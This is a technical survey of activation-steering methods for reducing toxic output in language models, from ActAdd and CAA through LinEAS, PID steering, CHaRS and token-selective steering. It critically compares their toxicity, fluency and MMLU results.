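The method needs both prompts. With a vector from "Love" alone, GPT-2-XL (a base model) still continued "I hate you because" with insults, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" produced a compliment. The added vector can also be large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked at a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. The researchers roughly estimated that about 90% of the residual stream at that position then came from the vector.

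Turner and colleagues also tried random vectors as a control. At a coefficient of 1, a random vector of the same length changed the token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on what GPT-2-XL wrote about. This is good evidence that the anger vector's effect depends on its direction. But they ran the control only on GPT-2-XL and not in their toxicity test.

### ActAdd's toxicity scores

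For the toxicity test, Turner and colleagues steered Meta's base model OPT-6.7B and, judging by its name, a second base model, LLaMA-3-8B. Meta adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat-tuned versions. They drew 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, repeated this five times, and averaged Perspective's scores. They measured disfluency as the perplexity of the continuations under an OpenAI model, and relevance as the similarity between prompt and continuation, with a maximum of 1.

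| Model | Mean toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | .134 | 8.9 | .369 |
| OPT-6.7B, ActAdd | .112 | 13.8 | .329 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, unsteered | .114 | 6.3 | .391 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ActAdd | .108 | 6.7 | .365 |

Toxicity fell by about 16% for OPT and 5% for LLaMA-3. Perplexity rose by 55% for OPT but only slightly for LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's toxicity score dropped by only 0.006, to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the remaining toxicity score may be impossible to remove, because Perspective gives even harmless sentences scores a little above zero.

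Turner and colleagues describe these results as state of the art. To support this, they compared ActAdd with older methods using scores copied from earlier papers, mostly from *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), which also used OPT-6.7B and 1,000 random prompts. PREADD is a decoding method that runs the model on the prompt alone and again with a toxic prefix in front, then shifts the token probabilities away from those of the prefixed run. PREADD-S always uses the same prefix, while PREADD-D picks a toxic sentence similar to the prompt. FUDGE, another decoding method, adjusts the probabilities with a small toxicity classifier.

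PREADD-D had the lowest copied score, .122, and ActAdd's .112 is 8% below it. But the two methods started from different places. Pei and colleagues measured .152 for OPT without any intervention, whereas Turner and colleagues measured .134. The comparison looks different when each method's score is set against the baseline from its own paper:

| Method on OPT-6.7B | Unsteered | With the method | Change |
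|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | .134 | .112 | −16% |
| PREADD-D | .152 | .122 | −20% |
| FUDGE | .152 | .128 | −16% |
| PREADD-S | .152 | .134 | −12% |
| Prompting | .152 | .200 | +32% |

ActAdd no longer leads, though even this comparison is rough because FUDGE requires a different sampling procedure from the one used for its baseline. Still, the two measurements of unsteered OPT differ by .018, almost twice the .010 by which ActAdd beat PREADD-D, so it isn't possible to tell from the copied scores which method is better.

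Prompting still raises toxicity against the new baseline, though by less than the difference between .200 and .134. The instruction's wording may have contributed, because Pei and colleagues adapted it from PREADD's toxic prefix, which mentions threats, stereotypes and profanity.

Sampling settings probably explain part of the gap between the two baselines. Pei and colleagues sampled from all of the model's token probabilities. Turner and colleagues set top-p to 0.3, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 30% of the probability, and they also penalised repetition. A low top-p makes text much more predictable, which is probably the main reason why unsteered OPT had a disfluency of 8.9 in Turner and colleagues' paper and 49.9 in Pei and colleagues', though the two teams also used different OpenAI models to calculate it. ActAdd's better disfluency score is therefore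 not evidence that it produces more fluent text than the copied methods.

The two sets of scores may also have come from different versions of Perspective. The PREADD paper appeared in July 2023, and Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, so at least some of the ActAdd scoring happened later. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, and Turner and colleagues reused the old scores instead of rescoring the old text. Their significance test doesn't account for this, because it compares five ActAdd averages with a copied score that it treats as exact and as coming from the same set-up.

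The choice of competitors also favoured ActAdd. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare lighter interventions. That restriction is reasonable, but it supports a narrower claim than "state of the art". They also left out a method with a reported toxicity of .043, because they couldn't reproduce that result and considered its disfluency of 54.6 too high for practical use. Yet they kept PREADD-D, which had a disfluency of 56.6. The experiment does support a modest reduction in toxicity for OPT and a very small one for LLaMA-3.

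### Averaging over many examples

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than toxicity, and a vector from a single pair includes all the differences. An obvious remedy is to average over many pairs, so that the accidental differences tend to cancel. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Their method, usually shortened to CAA, calculates

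v = (1/n)·Σ_i [a(p_i, y_i⁺) − a(p_i, y_i⁻)]

Here p_i is a question, y_i⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, y_i⁻ is the letter of the other answer, and a is the residual stream at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The two texts in a pair differ by only one token. During generation, CAA adds v at every position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are chat-tuned. They studied seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, but ran no toxicity benchmark. For the 13B model, the average probability of the refusing answer was .78 without steering, .86 with the vector added and .56 with it subtracted. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell in both cases, from .63 without steering to .60 with the vector added and .56 with it subtracted. By the formula for separating directional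 and general effects, the directional part was .02 and the general part was −.05, so most of that small change did not depend on the vector's direction.

The same calculation works for toxicity. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the average activations were (3, 1) for toxic text and (1, 2) for neutral text. The steering vector is then

v = (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1)

If the model's current activation is (2, 1) and the steering strength is 0.5, steering moves it to

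(2, 1) + 0.5·(−2, 1) = (1, 1.5)

The dot product h·v measures how far the activation h lies along the direction from toxic to neutral. It is −5 for the toxic average and 0 for the neutral average. The activation started at −3, 40% of the way to neutral, and steering raised it to −0.5, 90% of the way. A strength of 0.5 adds 2.5, half the distance between the two averages, wherever the activation starts.

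This is a problem if the text was already harmless. An activation already at the neutral average, (1, 2), moves to (0, 2.5), which is as far past neutral as the other activation moved towards it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a major limitation of CAA, which is that it adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can have different results in different contexts. A large strength makes the problem worse. At a strength of 3, the activation (2, 1) would end up at (−4, 4), far from both averages.

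Later toxicity studies often include CAA as a baseline, but they don't always implement the original method. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), for instance, applies it to the outputs of all attention layers, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at a single layer. A "CAA" score in a toxicity table may therefore be weak evidence about the version Panickssery and colleagues tested on Llama 2 Chat.

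### Mean-centring

Sometimes a researcher has examples of the text a model should write but no natural opposite to subtract. Using the average activation of the examples as the steering vector tends to work badly, because activations in a language model share a large offset that has nothing to do with the topic. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model each activation on the example texts as

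x_i = α_i·f + b + n_i

where f is the direction for the shared property, α_i is how strongly text i shows it, b is the common offset, and n_i is everything particular to that text. Averaging many examples cancels most of the n_i and leaves a multiple of f, plus b. The average activation on a sample of ordinary training text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves f.

They illustrated the offset with vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2-XL. Without mean-centring, all three vectors were closest to the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector was closest to words such as "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to words such as "victorious".

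The two-dimensional example shows the same problem. Half of the neutral average (1, 2) is (0.5, 1), and adding it to the activation (2, 1) gives (2.5, 2). The dot product with the steering vector (−2, 1) is still −3, so the activation is no closer to neutral. Now suppose that a quarter of ordinary text is toxic and the rest is neutral, which makes the overall average (1.5, 1.75). Subtracting this from the neutral average gives (−0.5, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the original steering vector and is a quarter as long.

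If a share q of ordinary text is toxic, mean-centring on neutral text gives q times the full vector. Only about 2% of the web pages that Gehman and colleagues scored were toxic. At that share, the useful part of the vector could be tiny compared with other differences between the two samples, such as topic or style. Examples strongly opposed to toxicity should therefore work better than examples that are merely free of it.

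Jorgensen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a base model. They had the model continue the first halves of toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset, so their scores aren't comparable with results on RealToxicityPrompts. A RoBERTa classifier, also trained on Jigsaw data, scored the continuations. Steering with a mean-centred vector built from "loving" text by GPT-3.5 gave less toxic continuations than ActAdd or the same vector without mean-centring.

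A mean-centred vector for non-toxic comments reduced toxicity less, but it did not make the text much more positive. This is arguably the more useful result, since a developer who wants a less toxic model may not want a more affectionate one. ActAdd's "Love" and "Hate" vector also makes text more positive, and Turner and colleagues used it for that purpose on film reviews as well as to reduce toxicity. However, Jorgensen and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest toxicity and compared the methods only on toxicity and sentiment. Neither score measures fluency, so the ranking might change if all the methods had to produce equally fluent text.

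### Choosing attention heads

A more selective method than editing the residual stream changes only the attention heads whose outputs carry information about the property. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), to make models more truthful. They recorded each head's output at the last token of true and false answers to questions, then trained a linear probe for each head to tell them apart. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out answers.

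ITI then selects the K heads with the most accurate probes and changes the output x of each one at every step of generation:

x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 from false towards true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. Scaling by σ means that a head whose output normally varies little is shifted only slightly. The researchers had no theory for choosing K and α, so they tried a range of values.

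Inference-Time Intervention tested its method, ITI, on LLaMA-7B, a base model, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned models derived from it. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, ITI raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering could make answers less helpful, because a model can avoid saying anything false by always answering "I have no comment."

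The original ITI experiments didn't measure toxicity. Later researchers adapted ITI by training the probes on toxic and non-toxic text, and some have applied it to base models trained with different amounts of toxic text. The adaptation assumes that the heads whose probes detect toxicity most accurately are the best places to intervene, but probe accuracy alone can't establish that.

### DeStein

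DeStein, a method designed specifically to reduce toxicity, combines ITI's focus on attention heads with averages over pairs of texts. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT2-large write 10,000 texts without a prompt and kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of these politely with the same meaning. They then discarded pairs in which the model assigned one text a much higher probability than the other, since such pairs might differ in fluency as well as toxicity. Finally, they added a toxic or non-toxic cue to each remaining text and picked 20 pairs at random.

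For each attention head, DeStein averages the difference between the non-toxic and toxic texts to get a vector z. It also trains a probe for each head and uses the probe's accuracy as a weight, so that during generation the head's output h becomes

h′ = h + α_probe·α_strength·z

ITI leaves most heads unchanged, whereas DeStein changes all of them by different amounts.

The main test used GPT2-large with 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations of each. Li, Jiang and colleagues rescored the prompts and the baselines so that all scores came from the same version of Perspective, which avoids the main problem with the ActAdd comparison. They also included fine-tuning methods. They then tested five larger models on 1,000 prompts of each kind. All six are base models:

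| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | .557 → .203 | .567 → .061 | 27.3 → 37.8 |
| GPT2-XL | .560 → .322 | .590 → .160 | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | .622 → .437 | .661 → .382 | 16.1 → 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | .506 → .291 | .500 → .157 | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | .539 → .296 | .550 → .170 | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | .543 → .353 | .560 → .190 | 17.0 → 20.3 |

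On GPT2-large, DeStein reduced expected maximum toxicity by 64%. The strongest competing method was DExperts, which runs additional models trained on toxic and non-toxic text during decoding. Its expected maximum toxicity was .270 and its perplexity was 74.4, so DeStein's text was less toxic and more fluent by these measures. DeStein added 14% to the generation time, compared with 246% for DExperts.

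The reductions for the larger models were 30% to 45%. This doesn't necessarily mean that fixed directions work less well in larger models, because Li, Jiang and colleagues steered them less strongly and obtained the toxic texts differently. The larger models rarely wrote toxic text without a prompt, so the researchers prompted them with toxic sentences from *ParaDetox*. OPT had the worst result, with a toxicity probability of .382 after steering, even though its perplexity had doubled.

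DeStein lowered LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on MMLU from 55.7% to 53.0%. Fine-tuning the same model on non-toxic text lowered accuracy to the same level but left expected maximum toxicity at .473, compared with .353 for DeStein. This is fairly strong evidence that DeStein works better than this type of fine-tuning, at least by Perspective's measure of toxicity. But DeStein also used Perspective to select the toxic texts for GPT2-large's steering vectors, so some of the improvement on GPT2-large may be specific to Perspective's definition of toxicity.

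### Which parts of DeStein matter

The probe weights contribute almost nothing. When Li, Jiang and colleagues replaced them with one weight for all heads in a smaller test with 100 prompts, expected maximum toxicity rose only from .203 to .207 at the same perplexity. Probe accuracy ranges from about 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect probe, so the best head can receive at most about twice the weight of a useless one.

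A stricter selection of heads made little difference either. Steering only the half of the heads with the most accurate probes gave a toxicity of .262 at a perplexity of 33.2. Steering all the heads at a lower strength did about as well, with .270 at 32.1, and steering only the half with the least accurate probes still gave .315 at 31.0. Probe accuracy therefore poorly predicts where steering will work for toxicity in GPT2-large. The type of component matters more, since steering the feed-forward layers instead of the attention heads left toxicity at .404 and raised perplexity to 148.

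The source of the example texts seems to matter too. When Li, Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT2-large's own toxic texts with pairs from *ParaDetox*, toxicity rose from .203 to .327. But perplexity fell from 39.4 to 32.1, so part of the increase comes from weaker steering. At a perplexity of 32.1, vectors from the model's own texts gave a toxicity of .270. Their advantage at equal fluency is therefore .057, less than half the original difference of .124.

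Like every fixed direction, DeStein's also has the weakness of changing harmless text as much as toxic text. On GPT2-large, DeStein lowered the toxicity probability from .839 to .111 for toxic prompts and from .296 to .012 for non-toxic ones. Perplexity rose by 39% in both cases, even though continuations of the non-toxic prompts had much less toxicity to remove. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a toxicity classifier so that steering applies only when needed.

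### What has overtaken fixed directions

More recent studies have retested the older methods on newer models. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) compared ActAdd, CAA and a version of ITI with newer methods on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, using 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a RoBERTa classifier. The newer methods steer the layers in order, calculating the change for each layer after steering the earlier ones. They generally reduced toxicity more than the fixed directions did, and the paper's own method reduced it most. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports further reductions of up to 43% in classifier-measured toxicity compared with one of these sequential methods.

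Other researchers keep the fixed direction but vary its strength with the text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* applies this to CAA and ITI on two Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2 2B. At any given level of toxicity, CAA and ITI had higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity with varying strength than in their original form. *GAPS* found that, at the same toxicity, steering only some tokens gave lower perplexity than steering all of them equally. These comparisons come from researchers promoting new methods, but several comparisons gave similar results, and they are consistent with the 39% rise in perplexity that DeStein caused on harmless prompts.

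Fixed directions remain useful as baselines for new methods. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses ITI and ActAdd this way on Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each method, it reports the largest reduction in toxicity that keeps perplexity within an acceptable margin of the unsteered model's. This allows a much fairer comparison than the copied scores in the original ActAdd paper.

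Most of these newer tests also appear to use base models, but the model names don't always make this clear. "Qwen 2.5 (7B)" refers to a base model, but Alibaba uses the plain name "Qwen3-1.7B" for the chat-tuned version and adds "Base" to the name of the base model. *GAPS* lists its model as Qwen-3 (1.7B), so it may have steered a chat-tuned model.

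## Continuation tests on base models: learned maps, sparse features and selective steering

Steering with a fixed vector changes the activations for harmless text as much as those for toxic text, which is one of the main reasons it makes a model's output worse. Newer methods try to limit the damage in three ways. Some change each activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. Others build the steering vector from narrow features, which should leave unrelated properties of the text unchanged. The rest steer only some tokens, or only some components of each activation.

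Most tests of these methods use small base models and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On Gemma 2 2B, the best methods cut the share of toxic continuations from around 4% to below 1%, and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. In one of the same tests, a fixed vector cut the share to 1.2% with a similar drop in MMLU, so the newer methods' advantage over a fixed vector is smaller than their full reduction in toxicity.

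### Turning toxic neurons down

AurA, a method from 2024, multiplies activations instead of adding to them. It first measures how well each neuron (here, a single entry in a layer's activation vector) separates toxic from non-toxic sentences. During generation, as Rodríguez and colleagues describe it, AurA reduces each neuron's activation in proportion to that ability, by a large amount for good detectors of toxicity and not at all for neurons that do no better than chance.

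Multiplying activations can alter harmless text less than adding a constant to them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 in an insult and 0.2 in a recipe. Halving it removes 3 in the insult but only 0.1 in the recipe. Subtracting 3 from both would have the same effect on the insult but would lower the recipe's activation to −2.8, a value the neuron may never take in ordinary text.

AurA reduces toxicity modestly, with little loss of general capability. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports that it lowered the toxic fraction from 4.17% to 2.12% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% on Llama3-8B. MMLU stayed within 0.2 points of its original value on both models, though perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly. CAA, which adds a fixed vector, lowered the toxic fraction further, to 1.20% on Gemma2-2B and 1.82% on Llama3-8B, but MMLU fell by 1 to 1.5 points.

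### Matching the spread as well as the average

Suppose a neuron's activation on toxic sentences has an average of 3 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while on non-toxic sentences it has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5. A constant shift of −2 lines up the two averages but leaves the spread twice as large as it should be. A map that multiplies as well as adds can match both:

T(x) = 1 + 0.5(x − 3)

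A strongly toxic activation, x = 5, lies two spreads above the toxic average. The constant shift moves it to 3, which is four spreads above the non-toxic average, so the later layers would almost never have received such a value from non-toxic text. The map moves it to 1 + 0.5·2 = 2, which is only two spreads above the non-toxic average. In general, the map places an activation as many spreads from the non-toxic average as it was from the toxic average.

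If both sets of activations follow a bell curve, this is the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the smallest average squared movement. Its general form is

T(x) = m_target + (s_target/s_source)·(x − m_source)

where m is an average and s is a spread. If the two spreads are equal, the formula reduces to a constant shift. As *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* points out, steering with a difference of averages therefore amounts to assuming that toxic and non-toxic activations differ only in their average.

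Linear-AcT, an earlier method by some of the LinEAS researchers, fits a map of this kind to each neuron in the layers it steers. Treating each neuron separately keeps the calculation simple but ignores correlations between neurons. A sequential version fits the layers in order, so it measures layer 11, for example, only after steering layer 10. Steering layer 10 already moves the activations in layer 11 part of the way, and a map that ignored this would move them too far.

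Fitting the layers in order seems to matter more than matching the spread. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* also tested Mean-AcT, which shifts the averages and leaves the spread alone. Fitting the layers in order lowered Mean-AcT's toxic fraction from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B. Sequential Linear-AcT, which also matches the spread, reached only 1.00% and 1.68% and damaged the two models about as much. This comparison gives no sign that matching the spread reduces toxicity, although the argument for it is sensible.

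Linear-AcT also still disturbs harmless text. In the example, an activation of 1 is the average for non-toxic text, so an ideal method would leave it unchanged. Linear-AcT moves it to 0, half as far as the constant shift would. It treats every activation as though it came from toxic text, which *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* criticises as a naive assumption that most steering methods share.

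### Fitting all the layers together

Sequential fitting takes account of what earlier layers have done, but it chooses each map without regard to its effect on later layers. LinEAS, the method that Rodríguez and colleagues propose, trains all the maps at once. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run toxic sentences through the model with the current maps in place, and record the activations at every steered layer.
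2. Compare them with the activations that non-toxic sentences produce in the unmodified model.
3. For each neuron, sort both sets of values and average the squared differences between values of the same rank.
4. Add up the results over all neurons and layers, and adjust every map to make the total smaller.

For example, if a neuron's activations are 4, 2 and 3 on three toxic sentences and 1, 0.5 and 1.5 on three non-toxic ones, sorting gives the pairs (2, 0.5), (3, 1) and (4, 1.5). The squared differences are 2.25, 4 and 6.25, and their average is about 4.2. The total is zero only if the steered toxic sentences and the non-toxic ones give every neuron the same set of values.

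LinEAS needs very little data. Rodríguez and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset and trained for 1,000 steps, which took about nine and a half minutes, compared with 16 seconds for Linear-AcT. They scored continuations of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with the RoBERTa classifier, and repeated this four times. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS reduced the toxic fraction from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT reduced it to 1.60%. With LinEAS, MMLU fell by 0.8 points and perplexity rose from 14.8 to 15.5.

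Gemma2-2B gave the best result of the four models. The toxic fraction fell from 3.00% to 1.07% on Qwen-1.5B, but only by about half on the two larger models, from 4.30% to 2.30% on DeepSeek-7B and from 3.92% to 1.88% on Qwen-7B. Linear-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS on DeepSeek-7B, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Rodríguez and colleagues report each method's results for the type of layer where it worked best, so all of these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

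One demanding competitor to LinEAS was fine-tuning each model with reinforcement learning. The reward came from the same RoBERTa classifier that later scored the results, a large advantage that no other method had. On RealToxicityPrompts, LinEAS matched fine-tuning on Qwen-1.5B and slightly beat it on Gemma2-2B. But on the harder prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, fine-tuning did better on all four models, often by a lot. It lowered Qwen-7B's toxic fraction from 25.2% to 6.6%, while LinEAS lowered it only to 15.4%. Part of this gap may come from the fine-tuned models learning to produce toxic text that the classifier misses. Still, the results on Gemma2-2B and RealToxicityPrompts make LinEAS look too good compared with fine-tuning.

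### Correcting errors that persist across layers

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* borrows its method from engineering. The paper argues that ordinary steering never fully closes the gap between toxic and non-toxic activations, because each layer's correction is proportional to the remaining gap while the layer itself keeps introducing new differences. A heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the actual and desired temperature has the same flaw. It never quite warms a cold room to the desired temperature, because at that temperature it would be off.

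Engineers usually solve this problem with a PID controller, which adds two terms to the proportional one. The integral term adds up past gaps, so a small gap that persists eventually produces a larger correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing, which keeps the integral term from overshooting. In PID steering, layers take the place of time, and the vector for layer k is

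u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here r(k) is the difference between the average non-toxic and toxic activations at layer k, after steering the earlier layers, and the three K's are the weights of the terms. If the differences in three successive layers are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 1.0 + 0.1·3.2 + 0.05·(−0.2) = 1.31, compared with 1.0 without the two extra terms.

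Over ten runs, PID steering lowered the toxic fraction from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. The fairest comparison is sequential Mean-AcT, the same method without the integral and derivative terms, which reached 0.68% and 1.21% respectively. The extra terms seem to help, but the differences are about as large as the reported spread between runs. PID steering also lowered MMLU on Gemma2-2B slightly more than Mean-AcT did, by 1.8 points compared with 1.3.

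The paper describes these results as an eightfold reduction in toxicity according to both the classifier and a language-model judge, but its figures support this only for the classifier. The judge, Llama3-8B-Instruct, flagged 13.4% of Gemma2-2B's continuations before steering and 2.9% after, a 4.6-fold reduction. For Llama3-8B, the reduction was 3.4-fold. The judge flagged about three times as many continuations as the classifier before steering and about six times as many after. This ratio may have risen because steering removes crude abuse more thoroughly than subtler hostility that the classifier tends to miss, although it could also reflect the judge's false alarms.

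The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on how strongly the layers amplify differences, the integral term removes the part of the gap that steering can correct. The proof covers only average activations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the text. A model could in principle have the right averages and still write abuse in response to particular prompts.

### Different shifts for different kinds of toxicity

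Threats, slurs and sexual insults may occupy different regions of activation space, in which case a single average would describe none of them well. Suppose toxic activations form two equally common clusters at 2 and 6, and non-toxic activations form two at 1 and 8. The overall averages are 4 and 4.5, so a fixed vector shifts every activation by +0.5. This moves the toxic cluster at 2 to 2.5, further from the nearby non-toxic cluster at 1.

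*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* addresses this problem by giving each toxic cluster its own shift. Its method, CHaRS, groups the toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters, then matches toxic clusters to non-toxic ones in a way that keeps the total squared distance small. In the example, it would match 2 with 1 and 6 with 8, giving shifts of −1 and +2. An activation between the toxic clusters receives a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on the nearer cluster. If an activation at 3 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it moves by 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·2 = −0.4. In practice, CHaRS can also match one toxic cluster partly to each of several non-toxic ones.

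The paper compares CHaRS with Linear-AcT, steering the layers in order in both cases:

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic fraction | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Gemma2-2B | MMLU | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic fraction | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% |
| Llama3-8B | MMLU | 65.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic fraction | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% |
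| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

The toxic fraction under CHaRS was 21% to 43% lower than under Linear-AcT. The largest reduction, on Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to about eight fewer toxic continuations per thousand. CHaRS also did better on all three models when judged by a language model.

The paper is too generous in concluding that CHaRS does not reduce the models' general usefulness. Gemma2-2B lost 2.3 points on MMLU with CHaRS and 1.3 with Linear-AcT. CHaRS also led to higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than Linear-AcT for all three models. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger steering. On the two larger models, the MMLU loss was only 0.2 points greater with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT, so the case for CHaRS is stronger there.

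### Steering along sparse features

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries at each position, and single entries rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to translate these vectors into more readable terms. Its first half, the encoder, turns a vector h into a much longer list of numbers, f_1(h), f_2(h) and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector as

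h ≈ f_1(h)·d_1 + f_2(h)·d_2 + …

Each f_i is a feature, and each d_i is that feature's fixed direction in activation space. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active features. As a result, many features each come to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a topic or a tone.

An autoencoder may make steering more precise. If many of the insults in a dataset are about football, the difference between the average toxic and non-toxic activations will include football as well as insults, and steering with it may make the model avoid football. An autoencoder might represent one of these insults as 4·d_insult + 2·d_football. Subtracting 4·d_insult would then remove the insult component and keep the football component.

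In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built a toxicity vector from such features. They took 200 texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 and 200 with scores of at most 0.2, and calculated how much more active each feature was on the toxic texts. They then added the directions of the ten features with the largest differences and scaled the sum to a length of 1. Automatic selection is convenient, but it could pick a feature for a minority that the toxic texts often mention.

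*Breaking Bad Tokens* tested this kind of steering at three levels of aggressiveness on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. At the stronger settings, the steering reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than competing methods. GPT-2 Small's text could become noticeably less fluent, though scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

The paper also found that larger autoencoders made steering less effective. In a larger autoencoder, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for insults might become separate features for insults about intelligence, appearance and so on, and subtracting one of them leaves the others in place.

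Features may not be better than simple averages in general. Eshraghi and colleagues cite AxBench, a comparison of steering methods in which simple baselines could rival methods based on sparse autoencoders. They therefore used the same vector for every method they compared on a given model and task, and varied only which tokens each method steered.

### Steering only when the text needs it

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) can be added to almost any existing method. At each steered layer, a simple classifier estimates how much the current activation resembles toxic text, as a number g between 0 and 1. If T(x) is what the existing method would turn the activation x into, DSAS replaces x with

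(1 − g)·x + g·T(x)

The map from the earlier example moves a toxic activation of 5 to 2. With a g of 0.9, the result is 0.1·5 + 0.9·2 = 2.3, close to the full effect. The map alone would move a harmless activation of 1 to 0, but with a g of 0.1, the result is 0.9·1 + 0.1·0 = 0.9.

To train the classifiers, researchers need toxic texts and a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. They average the activations over each text because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. An activation has thousands of entries, so with few examples a classifier could separate the two sets by chance. To reduce this risk, DSAS first reduces the activations to the few directions along which they vary most.

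The classifier learns from averages over whole texts but has to judge single tokens. The opening of an abusive sentence may look harmless, so the steering could come late. Despite this weakness, DSAS improved both CAA and ITI. Training it jointly with LinEAS required a penalty for changing the control texts. Without the penalty, the values of g all rose to nearly 1, and the method reverted to ordinary LinEAS.

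Other methods, such as *GAPS*, select which components of the activation to steer. AUSteer, as Eshraghi and colleagues describe it, changes only some entries of the activation vector but does so at every token. LinEAS can do something similar through a penalty that pushes most of its maps towards leaving their neurons unchanged. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues got roughly the same reduction in toxicity while steering only about 1% of the neurons, and perplexity and MMLU both improved. When they trained for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, however, the model's general performance gradually declined, which they attribute to overfitting.

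### Choosing tokens on a fixed budget

Eshraghi and colleagues give every method the same budget, meaning the share of tokens it may steer. In each comparison, the methods also use the same steering strength and layer, so they differ only in which tokens they steer. If one method steered 20% of tokens and another steered 80%, a difference in their results may be weak evidence of which one selects tokens better.

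The simpler of the two methods, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation lies in the non-toxic direction and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold, which depends on the budget. CFP uses only the current token, so it can't distinguish a single harsh word in a friendly sentence from the start of a long tirade.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory of recent tokens. Like PID steering, it borrows from control theory, but it applies the idea along the text instead of across layers. Let e_t be the amount by which token t falls short of a target level of alignment with the non-toxic direction, and let ē_t be a running average of these shortfalls over roughly the last five tokens. CLABS steers the token with probability

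p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2·ē_t

where p_0 depends on the budget, and values below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. If every recent token has fallen short by 0.5, the last two terms add 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to the probability. If the shortfalls alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, a token with a shortfall of 0.5 adds only about 0.51. Memory therefore makes a difference at these settings, but a fairly small one.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both methods on two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At every budget, CFP and CLABS reduced toxicity more than steering random tokens or tokens at which the model was uncertain about the next word. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times as large. On Gemma 2 2B with a budget of half the tokens, steering random tokens lowered the mean toxicity score by 0.12. CLABS lowered it by 0.21 without its memory and by 0.24 with it, so most of the benefit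 came from using information from the current token.

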